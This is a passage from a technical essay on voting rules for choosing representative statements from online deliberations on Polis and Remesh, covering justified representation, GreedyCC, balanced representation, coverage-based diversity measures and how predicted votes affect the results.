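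They prove by contradiction that the rule satisfies ordinary JR. Suppose *n*/*k* people all approve some statement, but none of them approves anything on the winning slate. Adding their statement would gain at least *n*/*k* points. Dropping each of the slate's *k* statements in turn would cause *k* separate losses. A participant who approves *j* of the statements accounts for 1/*j* of a point in each of *j* losses, which is one point in total, and the unrepresented group accounts for none. The losses therefore add up to less than *n*, so the smallest is less than *n*/*k*. Swapping that statement for the group's would raise the score, so the slate could not have been the winner. In the example, dropping a3 from a1, a2, a3 loses 2 points and adding b1 gains 4.

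The winning slate is hard to find. There are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose ten of the 3,940 statements from Bowling Green, and the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

Halpern and colleagues describe a practical alternative that starts with any slate and swaps one statement for another whenever this gains at least *n*/*k*² points. When no such swap remains, the slate satisfies extended JR, even if its score isn't the highest possible. In the example, a swap must gain at least 1.33 points. Starting from a1, a2, a3, the procedure swaps a3 for b1, gains 2 points and stops at the winning slate. If it starts from a1, b1, c1, it makes no swap, because the best one gains only one point.

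This procedure and the full rule also guarantee a minimum average approval within a group, which partly makes up for the weakness of a requirement that covers only one member. If a group is large enough for two places and its members all approve the same statement, they approve on average at least one statement on the slate.

A more obvious shortcut is to fill the places one at a time, always adding the statement that gains the most points. Sweden briefly used this method in the early 1900s. It can violate even ordinary JR when there are six or more places. Aziz and colleagues construct a case with 1,199 voters and ten places in which 120 voters agree on a candidate but get no representation, although their group exceeds the JR threshold of 119.9 voters.

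### GreedyCC

GreedyCC, which Revel and colleagues took from earlier work on committee elections, also fills places one at a time, but it does guarantee JR. It first selects statements for large groups that are not yet represented. The mediator can then fill any remaining places using any score for statements, such as total approvals, a bridging score or a computer's rating of how respectful the wording is.

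The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with an empty slate and treat every participant as unrepresented.
2. For each statement, count its supporters among the unrepresented participants.
3. If any statement has at least *n*/*k* of these supporters, add the one with the most. Treat its supporters as represented and go back to step 2.
4. If no statement has that many, fill the remaining places with the highest-scoring statements not yet on the slate.

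In the example, GreedyCC first selects one of the a-statements, say a1, which has six supporters. This leaves participants 7 to 12. All four supporters of b1 are among them, so GreedyCC selects b1 next. Only participants 11 and 12 remain, which is too few for a claim, so the procedure moves to step 4.

The third place depends on which score is used. If statements are scored by total approvals, it goes to a2 or a3, which gives the same slate as proportional approval voting. If they are scored by their lowest approval rate in any group, it goes to x, and the slate a1, b1, x represents both large groups while still including the bridging statement.

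GreedyCC always satisfies JR before it runs out of places. Each statement it adds in step 3 represents at least *n*/*k* people who were not yet represented, so *k* such statements would represent everyone. If it reaches step 4 before adding *k* statements, no unrepresented group is large enough for JR to require its representation.

### The price of representation

Reserving places for large groups can lower the slate's total score. Revel and colleagues measure the loss with the "price" of JR, which is the highest score any slate can reach divided by the highest score a slate satisfying JR can reach. A price of 1 means that requiring JR does not lower the highest possible score. In the twelve-person example, the highest-scoring slate collects 18 approvals and the highest-scoring JR slate collects 16, so the price is 18/16, or 1.125.

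Requiring JR can lower the score much more when the score comes from a classifier, a program that rates only the wording. The classifier might rate the statements that JR requires near zero and the rest highly, in which case the loss has no upper limit.

A score that depends on approvals is safer. If it gives zero to any statement that nobody approves, requiring JR lowers the highest possible total score by at most a factor of *k*. Any statement with at least one supporter can be part of some slate that satisfies JR, so the mediator can always keep the top-scoring statement, and no slate of *k* statements can score more than *k* times as much as that one.

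Bridging scores can reach this limit. Revel and colleagues give an example with twelve participants in two groups of six. Each group has a statement that only its own members support, and three other statements are supported by the same two people, one from each group. A statement's bridging score is its lowest approval rate in either group, which is 1/6 for each shared statement and zero for each group's own. With *k* = 3, a bridging rule selects the three shared statements, which have a total score of 3/6 but represent only two people. JR requires both groups' own statements, which leaves room for one shared statement and a total score of 1/6. The price of JR, which is the ratio of these totals, is therefore 3.

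The worst-case loss in score is smaller when participants fall into a few like-minded groups. Suppose everyone belongs to one of γ groups, with γ smaller than *k*, and each group has a statement that all its members approve. At most γ places are then enough to represent everyone, and the other *k* − γ can go to the highest-scoring statements. Requiring representation therefore lowers the total score by a factor of at most *k*/(*k* − γ), whichever scoring rule is used. With eight places, this limit is 1.33 for two groups but 8 for seven, so the result is reassuring only if the slate has many more places than there are groups.

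Because real groups are rarely unanimous, Revel and colleagues also ran simulations in which each person's preferences were a distorted copy of their group's. The simulations had 100 participants, split into two groups with opposite preferences, and ten statements were selected from 100. GreedyCC's average price was close to 1 when the members of each group largely agreed. It rose as they differed more, then fell when preferences became almost random, because hardly any large group then had a statement that all its members approved. The price was higher for bridging than for total approvals.

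### Ten questions about campus protests

Revel and colleagues used real opinions from two Remesh sessions held in the summer of 2024, each with about 300 people from a representative sample of Americans. The participants answered ten questions about campus protests and the right to assemble. Each question had between 105 and 310 participants and about as many statements. The researchers used Remesh's estimates of the missing votes and counted an approval wherever the estimated probability was above one half.

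For each question they selected eight statements using three scores:

- total approvals
- the lowest approval rate among left-, centre- and right-leaning participants
- the average of seven ratings by Perspective API, a set of classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit that rate qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and respect from the text alone.

They then repeated each selection with GreedyCC. The table gives the averages over the ten questions.

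| Score | Slates that satisfied JR without GreedyCC | Unrepresented share without GreedyCC | Unrepresented share with GreedyCC | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 3 of 10 | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval rate | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Text classifier | 10 of 10 | 5% | 2% | 1.12 |

Two of the classifier's figures differ from the text of the paper, which gives 4% for the unrepresented share without GreedyCC and 1.18 for the price. The figures in the text are probably errors, because the paper's results for the ten questions average 4.9% and 1.12.

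GreedyCC reduced the unrepresented share in 25 of the 30 comparisons, made no difference in four, and raised it from 0% to 1% in one. Using it lowered the slates' scores only slightly. A price of 1.05 means that the slate kept about 95% of the highest possible number of approvals, and even the classifier's slates kept about 89% of their score.

One question was how to restrict inappropriate protests. The most-approved slate included several statements favouring policing or punishment. GreedyCC replaced only one statement, a call for more police, with "Crowd control; dialogue", and the unrepresented share fell from 12% to 1%.

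The JR requirement doesn't explain these gains, because the original slate already satisfied it. All ten classifier slates did too, yet GreedyCC still cut their average unrepresented share by more than half. That improvement came from how GreedyCC chooses statements. Whenever it has to add a statement for a large group, it picks the one that represents the most people not yet represented, which JR doesn't require.

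JR alone can leave many people out in practice as well as in theory. On a question about how campus administrators handled the protests, 23% of the 308 participants, about 70 people, approved nothing on the bridging slate. The slate still satisfied JR because no 39 of these people approved the same statement. With GreedyCC, 2% of participants approved nothing on the slate.

The prices also measure the loss from using GreedyCC, which can be larger than the loss JR requires. Every classifier slate already satisfied JR, so the true price of JR for that score was 1. In the twelve-person example, too, the slate with the highest group-informed consensus score (x, a1, a2) satisfies JR, but GreedyCC would replace it with a1, b1, x and lose about 8% of the score. Many mediators would accept that loss because it reduces the share of people left unrepresented from 25% to 8%.

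The researchers were surprised that the classifier did well, because it ignores votes. They suggest that reasoned and respectful statements may appeal to many kinds of people. But they point out that Remesh's software may predict more agreement with longer statements, which the classifier tends to score higher. If so, the estimated votes explain part of the classifier's success. The experiment only reselected statements from finished discussions, so it cannot show how participants would have reacted to the new slates.

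### Balanced justified representation

GreedyCC satisfied JR with two statements on nine of the ten questions and with one on the other. The remaining six or seven statements on each slate were selected by score alone. Hafid and colleagues object that JR therefore guarantees nothing about roughly 75% of the slate.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with three voters and a slate of three statements. Voters 1 and 2 approve α and α′, and voter 3 approves β and β′. The slate α, β, β′ satisfies JR because every voter approves at least one statement on it. But voter 3 alone gets two of the three places, so a reader who assumed that the slate showed how common each opinion is would mistake the minority for the majority.

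Their remedy, balanced justified representation (BJR), limits how many people a single statement can represent. It requires a way of assigning every participant to one statement on the slate, with *n*/*k* participants for each, rounded up or down where necessary. Some participants may end up with a statement they don't approve. The slate satisfies BJR if, under at least one such assignment, no group of *n*/*k* or more of these people shares an approved statement. (The full definition also covers ratings on a scale, where a group can object if its members would all rate another statement above some common level that none of their assigned statements reaches.)

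With three voters and three places, each statement is matched to exactly one voter. On the slate α, β, β′, only one of voters 1 and 2 can be matched to α, so the other is matched to a statement they don't approve. Since *n*/*k* = 1, that voter alone can block the slate. On the slate α, α′, β, every voter can be matched to a statement they approve.

The equal shares make a slate easier to interpret, because each statement stands for about the same number of people. Without the balance requirement, a slate with one statement for a proposition and one against it would be acceptable even if far more people were on one side. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) call this "highly misleading" in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*.

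A small change to the greedy procedure achieves balance. After adding a statement, the mediator assigns only *n*/*k* of its supporters to it and keeps counting the rest when choosing later statements. Fish and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind always produces a slate that satisfies BJR. In the twelve-person example, it could assign participants 1 to 4 to a1 and participants 7 to 10 to b1. Participants 5, 6, 11 and 12 remain, and a2 and c1 tie for the last place with two supporters each. The result is one of the two slates that a simple proportional division allows.

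However, all 15 slates that satisfy JR in that example also satisfy BJR, including x, a1, a2. The mediator can assign participants 1, 7, 8 and 11 to x and everyone else to a1 or a2. Only participants 9, 10 and 12 are then assigned a statement they don't approve, and an objection needs four people. BJR prevents a large group from having too few places, but it does little for a group like B that only just reaches the threshold.

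The definition by Fish and colleagues is the one to use for BJR. Hafid and colleagues print a much stricter version for approval votes. It requires that whenever *n*/*k* or more people approve a statement, at least one of them is assigned to that statement, so every statement with enough supporters needs a place on the slate. In the twelve-person example, five statements have four or more supporters, so no slate of three could qualify.

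A slate that Hafid and colleagues present as satisfying BJR also fails the printed version. Their example has three participants and two places. The first participant approves m0, the second m0 and m1, and the third m1 and m2. The slate is m0 and m2. It fails because m1 isn't on it, although two people approve m1 and the threshold is 1.5. The slate satisfies the original definition, because the first two participants can be assigned m0 and the third m2, and each approves the assigned statement. In the same appendix, Hafid and colleagues write that BJR does not imply JR, but Fish and colleagues show that it does. The algorithm that Hafid and colleagues tested assigns participants in equal shares, so these errors don't by themselves undermine their results.

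### One statement each, or several?

The slate α, β, β′ fails both BJR and extended JR, but for different reasons. Under extended JR, voters 1 and 2 together deserve two statements, and each would benefit from having both. Under BJR, each person has a claim to one statement that represents them well, and the slate fails because α has to represent two people.

Fish and colleagues prefer the second approach because they treat a statement as a person's entire viewpoint. They imagine two people who each have a detailed statement that suits them perfectly and doesn't suit the other at all. Two blander statements suit both fairly well. Extended JR favours the bland pair because it adds up the value each person gets from both statements, whereas BJR requires the detailed pair. Fish and colleagues argue that a slate of vague, inoffensive statements would be little use to someone trying to understand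 the range of opinion.

That argument is persuasive for long answers that set out a whole position. It is weaker for Polis, where each short statement should contain a single idea. One such statement can't represent someone's full view of how to regulate taxis, but several together might, so proportional approval voting and extended JR seem better suited to Polis.

BJR can also under-represent a large group. Fish and colleagues give an example with six participants and four places, in which participants 1 to 3 share two approved statements and each of the others approves only a statement of their own. Participants 1 to 3 are half the participants, so they should have a claim to two of the four places. But BJR accepts a slate made up of the three individual statements and one statement that only participants 1 and 2 approve. This leaves only participant 3 without a suitable statement, and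 leaving out one person is not enough to violate BJR. Extended JR would reject that slate.

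## Selecting for variety and against repetition

A proportional slate can still be repetitive. In the twelve-person example, proportional approval voting selects a1, a2 and b1, although the same six people approve a1 and a2. Someone who wants variety would consider the second of these a wasted place. Researchers use "diversity" for several aims: reaching as many participants as possible, spanning the range of statements, and keeping near-duplicates off the slate.

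### Reaching people

The Chamberlin-Courant score is the share of participants who approve at least one statement on the slate:

CC(*W*) = (number of participants *i* for whom *A*ᵢ and *W* have a statement in common) / *n*

This score is the share of participants the slate represents, so a slate that leaves 17% unrepresented scores 83%. The maximum coverage rule picks the slate with the highest score, which in the example is a1, b1 and c1.

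Chamberlin and Courant proposed the rule named after them in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions* (1983). They wanted an elected body's deliberations to be representative as well as its decisions. In their version, voters rank the candidates. A version in which voters mark the candidates they approve of is now common in research on voting.

High coverage doesn't guarantee much variety. If everyone in a discussion about taxis approves "Passengers should be safe", any slate containing that statement scores 100%, whatever other statements it includes.

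### Spanning the statements and avoiding repetition

The other two measures compare statements with one another. Hafid and colleagues use the normalised Hamming distance, which is the share of participants who approve exactly one of the two statements. Participants 1, 9, 10 and 11 approve exactly one of b1 and x, so the distance between them is 4/12, or 0.33. The distance between a1 and a2 is zero.

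The coverage gap is the distance from the worst-covered unselected statement to its nearest selected one:

coverage gap(*W*) = the maximum, over all statements *o* not in *W*, of the minimum, over all statements *s* in *W*, of *d*(*o*, *s*)

A small gap means that every statement left out has something similar on the slate.

Redundancy concerns only the slate itself. Two statements count as near-duplicates, or "neighbours", if their distance is at most a threshold ε. The selected statements are sorted into clusters by linking neighbours, and chains count, so two statements can share a cluster because both are close to a third. Then:

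redundancy(*W*) = (*k* − number of clusters) / *k*

The table gives the three measures for five slates. Redundancy is shown at a strict threshold and at 0.8, which Hafid and colleagues use in their selection algorithm.

| Slate | Chamberlin-Courant score | Coverage gap | Redundancy, ε = 0.1 | Redundancy, ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3 | 50% | 0.83 | 67% | 67% |
| a1, a2, b1 | 83% | 0.50 | 33% | 33% |
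| a1, a2, x | 75% | 0.33 | 33% | 67% |
| a1, b1, x | 92% | 0.33 | 0% | 67% |
| a1, b1, c1 | 100% | 0.33 | 0% | 67% |

The slate a1, a2, x has as small a coverage gap as a1, b1, c1 because x is fairly close to both b1 and c1. But the slate is repetitive, and it leaves out participants 9, 10 and 12, who don't approve x. A mediator who reports only the coverage gap could therefore overlook them.

A more serious weakness is that the distance between any two unpopular statements is small, whatever they are about. If one person in a thousand approves a proposal for free buses and only one other person approves a ban on cars, the distance between the proposals is 0.002, so they count as near-duplicates because 998 people approve neither. Hafid and colleagues hope that a large coverage gap will reveal novel but unpopular statements that other rules ignore. It can do so when the slate contains only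 popular statements, but adding one unpopular statement closes most of the gap for all other unpopular statements.

Hafid and colleagues chose the Hamming distance because a 0 in their data means disapproval, so two people who both reject a statement agree about it. The Jaccard distance, an alternative, ignores people who approve neither statement. Because b1 and c1 have no supporters in common, their Jaccard distance is 1, the maximum, while their Hamming distance is 0.5. On Polis, where a 0 can also mean a pass, Jaccard is probably the safer choice.

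### Should two people count as much as six?

On the slate a1, b1, c1, group C's two members get one place, the same as group A's six. Lackner and Skowron (2017) give a starker example in *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules*, with 100 voters and three places. Sixty-six voters approve *a*, *b* and *c*, 33 approve *d*, and one approves *e*. The most-approved rule selects *a*, *b* and *c*. A proportional slate would be *a*, *b* and *d*. Maximum coverage selects *d*, *e* and one of *a*, *b* or *c*, so a single voter determines a third of the slate.

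Lackner and Skowron explain the difference by comparing how the rules behave when voters divide into separate parties. Proportional approval voting then matches the D'Hondt method, which many parliaments use to share out seats. D'Hondt gives each seat in turn to the party that would have the most votes per seat after receiving it. If we set x aside, group A takes the first place with 6, group B the second with 4, and group A the third with 6/2 = 3, ahead of group C's 2. Maximum coverage instead gives one place to as many parties as possible, starting with the largest, and doesn't guarantee a large party a second. Both rules add up points from each voter according to how many selected candidates the voter approves. Lackner and Skowron prove that, among rules of this kind, only proportional approval voting matches D'Hondt and only maximum coverage gives places to as many parties as possible,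 starting with the largest.

The two aims are compatible up to a point. A slate with maximum coverage always satisfies JR, because if a group large enough to violate JR were unrepresented, replacing some statement on the slate with one the group jointly supports would raise the coverage. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Justified Representation*, conclude that requiring JR does not reduce the maximum coverage, and that requiring extended JR reduces it by at most a quarter. The aims conflict over whether large groups should get second and third places on the slate. Chamberlin and Courant presented their rule as a form of proportional representation, and *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) notes that researchers have classed it under both aims.

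Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, give four reasons for preferring variety when summarising a deliberation:

- Including more people may be desirable in itself.
- More participants can see that the organiser took their input into account, which builds trust and encourages them to take part again.
- A varied slate gives a broader picture of what the group thinks, which matters more when there are many statements.
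- Groups may reason better when they consider a wider range of ideas, and the selected statements often become the basis for further discussion.

The last reason is the most persuasive for a slate that goes back to participants. If two a-statements make the same point, the second adds little to the discussion, while c1 may raise something new. Statements also don't vote as members of parliament do, so giving group C a place doesn't give it a third of the power. The argument about trust is less certain, because it assumes that people feel included when they see a statement they approved, even if somebody else wrote it and they care more about another subject.

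The case for proportionality is stronger in a report to decision-makers. A minister who reads three statements may well assume that they have similar support. Printing the number of supporters beside each one (6, 4 and 2) would correct that impression, but if a1 and a2 are separate demands, the report would still leave out one of the two things half the participants wanted.

Maximum coverage also tends to favour statements that have no supporters in common. In *Selecting Interlacing Committees*, Dong, Bullinger and colleagues (2025) propose counting the pairs of participants who approve the same selected statement. In the example, a1, b1 and c1 give 22 such pairs, each within a single group. Replacing c1 with x gives 26 pairs and links members of all three groups, but leaves participant 12 uncovered. Dong and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee more than half of the best possible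 result on both pairs and coverage at once.

### The greedy coverage algorithm

Finding the slate with the highest coverage is NP-hard, like finding the winner under proportional approval voting. The usual shortcut is a greedy algorithm that works like GreedyCC without the threshold of *n*/*k*. It keeps adding the statement approved by the most people who don't yet approve anything on the slate, even when few such people remain. In the example, it selects a1 and b1, as GreedyCC does, and then c1, which covers two more people, whereas x would cover only one.

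The greedy algorithm doesn't always find the best slate. Suppose a slate has two places, and participants 1 to 6 approve one statement, 7 to 12 approve another, and 4 to 10 approve a third. The algorithm picks the third statement first because it has the most supporters, seven. It then picks the first statement, which adds only participants 1 to 3, for a total of ten people. The first two statements together would have covered all twelve.

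The loss has a limit, which Lindeboom and colleagues derive as follows. Suppose the best slate reaches *N* people and the greedy slate is still *D* people short of that. The best slate's *k* statements would together reach at least *D* people the greedy slate has missed, so at least one of them would add *D*/*k* or more. The greedy algorithm adds at least as many, which leaves a shortfall of at most (1 − 1/*k*) × *D*. After *k* steps:

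people reached ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ) × *N*

The guarantee is 70% of the maximum for three places and 65% for ten. As the number of places grows, it falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

The gap between methods is smaller in real discussions. Lindeboom and colleagues filled in the missing votes in 18 Polis datasets and compared methods for choosing slates of eight. The better of their two algorithms, one of which was the greedy algorithm, scored on average 6.3% higher than the most-approved rule. This gain is modest, so the case for maximum coverage depends on how much the organiser values covering the additional people.

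An organiser may also want variety that the votes don't show, such as no more than two statements on any one topic. Lindeboom and colleagues allow for such quotas. With quotas, the greedy algorithm guarantees only half of the maximum, but a method that swaps statements can still get close to 63%. The swapping method gives extra credit for people who approve two or more selected statements, because they will still be represented if it later removes one of those statements.

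### Could a faster or better algorithm exist?

In 1998, Uriel Feige proved that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction larger than 1 − 1/e for slates of every size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. P ≠ NP means that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

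Lindeboom and colleagues also cite a more precise result. Assuming the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, any algorithm with a better guarantee needs roughly as long as trying every possible slate. The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of short logical conditions can all hold at once. Under that hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Under the gap version, it takes exponential time even to tell lists that can be fully satisfied from lists in which at least a fixed fraction of the conditions fail whatever values the variables take.

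Faster algorithms for 3-SAT disproved both hypotheses in October 2026. OpenAI published one, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another. The gap version is false too because any algorithm that solves 3-SAT can also tell the two kinds of list apart. The finer result is therefore unsupported, although it may still be true. As Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the failure of the hypothesis "doesn't mean their implications are false". Feige's result is unaffected because it assumes only P ≠ NP.

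OpenAI's algorithm also changes nothing for mediators. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. A mediator with a short slate may not need a guarantee anyway, because a computer can check all 68 million slates of five from the 98 statements in the Taiwanese discussion and pick the best.

### DiverseBJR

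Maximum coverage offers large groups only one place, while balanced justified representation (BJR) gives every statement an equal share of participants but permits repetition. Hafid and colleagues try to combine balance and variety in a method they call DiverseBJR. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Calculate the distance between every pair of statements and list each statement's neighbours, those within ε of it.
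2. Give each place a quota of *n*/*k* participants. If this isn't a whole number, round down and add one to as many of the first quotas as necessary.
3. For the next place, find all unselected statements with enough unmatched supporters to fill the quota. Select the one with the most. Break ties in favour of the statement with fewer neighbours, then the one with more supporters who approve none of its neighbours.
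4. If no statement can fill the quota, use another score to choose among statements that the algorithm hasn't excluded. Hafid and colleagues choose at random. If every statement is excluded, ignore the exclusions.
5. Match supporters to the selected statement, up to the quota, starting with those who approve the fewest remaining statements. Stop counting these people.
6. Exclude the selected statement's neighbours from step 4 in later rounds, but only if a feasibility check finds that the remaining quotas can be filled without them. Return to step 3 until the slate is full.

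The check simulates the remaining rounds. It starts with the largest quota, finds a statement with enough supporters, removes those supporters and moves to the next quota. It sometimes tries again with ties broken differently. If the simulation fills every quota, the algorithm goes ahead with the exclusion. Otherwise it excludes nothing, even though the simulation may have missed a solution.

Hafid and colleagues do not prove that the algorithm satisfies their formal definition of DiverseBJR, and the definition has a flaw. A slate fails if one of its statements can be swapped for another that has no neighbours among the rest of the slate and the new slate still satisfies BJR, even if the removed statement wasn't a near-duplicate of anything. With ε = 0.1 and the original definition of BJR, every slate in the example fails. For instance, a1, b1, c1 fails because a2 could replace a1, although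 the swap wouldn't change the slate's variety. The algorithm never tests the swap condition, so the flaw doesn't affect its results.

### What a threshold of 0.8 means

Hafid and colleagues set ε to 0.8, so two statements count as neighbours even if 80% of participants approve only one of them. If people voted on each statement by tossing a coin, the expected distance would be only 0.5. Two statements each approved by 40% of participants, with no supporter in common, are 0.8 apart and still count as neighbours.

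Two statements are neighbours unless their approval patterns are nearly opposite. The distance between them can't exceed the sum of their approval rates, so they are neighbours regardless of content if the rates add up to 80% or less. They are also neighbours if the rates add up to 120% or more, because too many people then approve both. In the twelve-person example, the only pairs that aren't neighbours are b1 with each of the a-statements, at a distance of 0.83. The statement c1 is a neighbour of all five others, although it shares a supporter only with x.

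This explains the odd last column of the earlier table. If redundancy uses the same threshold, a1, b1, c1 is as redundant as a1, a2, a3, because c1 links the other two statements in a chain. The slate with the lowest redundancy is a1, a2, b1, which contains two statements with identical supporters. A threshold near 0.1 would better match the ordinary meaning of "near-duplicate", but it would still group unpopular statements together.

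### Where the variety comes from

In the twelve-person example, each of the three places has a quota of four. The a-statements have six supporters each and tie on everything else, so suppose the algorithm selects a1. Participant 1 also approves x, so the algorithm matches four of participants 2 to 6 first, say 2 to 5. That leaves participants 1 and 6 to 12 unmatched.

The feasibility check then fails because filling the two remaining quotas would take all eight of these people, but participant 12 approves only c1, which has two supporters. The algorithm therefore excludes nothing, not even a2 and a3.

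In the next round, b1 and x tie with four unmatched supporters each. With ε = 0.8, b1 has two neighbours and x has five, so the tie-break selects b1. The algorithm matches participants 7 to 10, leaving 1, 6, 11 and 12. The check fails again because no statement has the support of all four.

No statement can fill the last quota either, so the algorithm chooses at random from a2, a3, c1 and x. Half the time it picks a2 or a3 and produces the same slate as proportional approval voting, which leaves participants 11 and 12 unrepresented. It represents everyone only when it picks c1, which happens a quarter of the time.

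The exclusion would fail at any threshold in this example, since the quotas can't be filled even with every statement available. Larger discussions have the same problem. The quotas add up to *n*, so until the algorithm makes its first random choice, the check can succeed only if every remaining participant can be matched to a statement they approve. One participant who approves nothing makes it fail. After a random choice, the check can succeed only if the remaining quotas are smaller than the one the algorithm has just failed to fill.

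Even when the check succeeds, the exclusion may have no effect, because step 3 ignores it. In Hafid and colleagues' three-person example, the algorithm selects m0 by a tie-break and matches its two supporters, which leaves only the person who approves m1 and m2. The check succeeds, since m2 can fill the remaining quota of one, so m1 is excluded. But m1 and m2 both have enough supporters for step 3, and another tie-break, not the exclusion, selects m2. The exclusion matters only if the algorithm later departs from the solution the check found and can't fill a quota.

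Most of DiverseBJR's variety must therefore come from its matching step and its tie-breaks. After matching people to a statement, the algorithm stops counting them, so a second statement with the same supporters is less likely to be chosen. Ordinary BJR algorithms do this too. The tie-breaks are new, but they apply only when statements have exactly equal support. If the researchers' code follows the published steps, any advantage over BJR in their tests probably comes from the tie-breaks.

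The feasibility check could be dropped. Step 3 ignores exclusions, so they can't prevent it from selecting a statement that fills a quota. In the example, dropping the check wouldn't help at ε = 0.8, because selecting a1 would exclude everything except b1, and the algorithm would have to ignore the exclusions to fill the last place. At ε = 0.1, selecting a1 would exclude only a2 and a3. If b1 again won the second place, the last would go to c1 or x, leaving at most one person unrepresented.

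## Selecting when most votes are missing

All the rules described so far require data on who approves which statements, but in real discussions most of that data is missing. Participants in the Taiwanese discussion about Uber submitted 197 statements. Halpern and colleagues report an average of 10.57 votes per person, or about 5% of the statements. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) lists 49,996 votes from 1,921 participants, or about 26 each (13%). The two papers may have used different versions of the data.

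The most-approved rule needs only each statement's approval rate, which a random sample of voters can estimate. Justified representation (JR), proportional approval voting and maximum coverage need more of the vote matrix, because they also depend on whether the supporters of one statement also support another. The platform can learn this only by asking the same people about both statements. If all 1,921 participants had each voted on 10.57 statements picked at random, only about five people would have voted on any given pair. With 26 votes each, the figure would be about 32.

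The gaps can be filled by predicting the missing votes or reduced by choosing more carefully which votes to ask for.

### Which votes are missing

One way to avoid blanks is to admit fewer statements. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed the voting records of 119 Polis conversations. The median participant voted on 93% of the statements available at the time in conversations with a short list of statements, but only 15% in open-ended ones. However, when the list is short, moderators have usually made much of the selection by hand before anyone votes.

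Where blanks remain, they depend partly on routing, the platform's choice of which statements each participant is shown. Polis picks the next statement at random, but some statements have a much better chance than others. Gelauff derives each statement's weight from the source code:

weight = [(1 − *p*) × (*E* + 1) × *a* × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *S* is the number of votes the statement has received. The smoothed shares of agreement and passes are *a* = (agreements + 1)/(*S* + 2) and *p* = (passes + 1)/(*S* + 2). *E* is the statement's distance from the centre of the opinion map, which is larger for statements that separate the groups. The last factor is a bonus for new statements, which falls from 9 with no votes to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten.

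The first few votes on a statement strongly affect its weight under this formula. If two statements have the same *E*, and the first three voters agree with one and pass on the other, the first has 256 times the weight of the second. If the three voters disagree with the second statement instead of passing, the ratio is 16. A statement that puzzles its first few readers may therefore be shown rarely for a long time, and its low vote count is weak evidence of what everyone else would think of it.

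Polis hasn't always used these weights. It gave every statement the same chance until January 2018, including during the discussion about Uber, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug.

Polis also assumes that authors agree with their own statements and records those votes automatically. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict their views on their own statements, and predicted disagreement in 18.5% of the cases with enough data. Many of these predictions may be wrong because the method relies on correlations between statements, but people do sometimes submit a view to see how others react to it.

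Remesh instead requests votes uniformly at random, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023). No statement loses votes because of its early results, but each one gets few votes, so the platform relies heavily on predicting the missing ones.

### Predicting the missing votes

Remesh's prediction model, STUMP, comes from Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*. It combines a language model, which reads the statements, with a latent factor model, which looks for patterns in the votes. The version that Lequeu and colleagues tested works as follows:

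1. A language model turns the text of each statement into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. STUMP converts the embedding into a shorter list, which gives the statement's position on several latent factors. Nobody names these factors or chooses them in advance.
3. Each participant gets a list of the same length, filled with random numbers at first.
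4. STUMP multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of approval between 0 and 1.
5. It adjusts the participants' lists and the conversion in step 2 until the probabilities fit the votes that people cast. It then calculates a probability for every blank.

The probability that participant *i* approves statement *s* is σ(*u*ᵢ · *W*ᵀ*e*ₛ), where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, *u*ᵢ is the participant's list, *W* is the conversion and *e*ₛ is the statement's embedding.

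Votes alone can't predict who will approve a statement that nobody has voted on yet, but STUMP can estimate this from how closely the statement's text resembles earlier statements. Konya, Qiu and colleagues report that the number of votes needed from each participant stays constant as the numbers of participants and statements grow.

Predictions make up nearly all of the resulting matrix. According to figures from Lequeu and colleagues, participants in the two Remesh sessions on which Revel and colleagues tested GreedyCC cast 13,613 votes for or against single statements, enough to fill about 2% of the matrix. The other 98% of the entries were predictions, though the model also learned from participants' choices between pairs of statements. After each question, Remesh shows participants what share of the group agrees with their answer, and Konya and colleagues explain that it calculates such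 totals from the completed matrix, including the predictions.

### The cut at 0.5

An approval matrix contains only 1s and 0s, so predicted probabilities have to be converted. Revel and colleagues, and later Hafid and colleagues, used a cutoff of 0.5, which gives the best single guess for each vote but can badly distort the totals. If every participant has a 55% chance of approving a statement, about 55% of them will approve it, but the matrix will show 100% approval, and if the chance is 45%, it will show none.

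The unrepresented share has the same problem. If someone has a 40% chance of approving each of eight selected statements, the matrix counts them as unrepresented. But if the eight approvals are independent, that person has a 98% chance of approving at least one statement.

A safer method would be to fill in the missing votes at random according to the probabilities, repeat this many times, and check how often each slate satisfies JR. Hafid and colleagues repeated their comparison of selection rules on a dataset with no missing votes, and the main findings held, so the cut probably doesn't explain them.

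### Who loses when a prediction is wrong

In the twelve-person example, group B is just large enough for JR to protect it. Suppose the software has to predict participant 10's vote on b1, which all four members approve, and wrongly predicts disapproval. The other 71 entries are correct, so the matrix is 98.6% accurate.

GreedyCC first selects a1, as before. But one wrong vote has left b1 with only three supporters, too few for JR to protect group B. If the mediator fills the remaining places by total approvals, they go to a2 and a3. This is the same slate as under the most-approved rule, and half the participants approve nothing on it.

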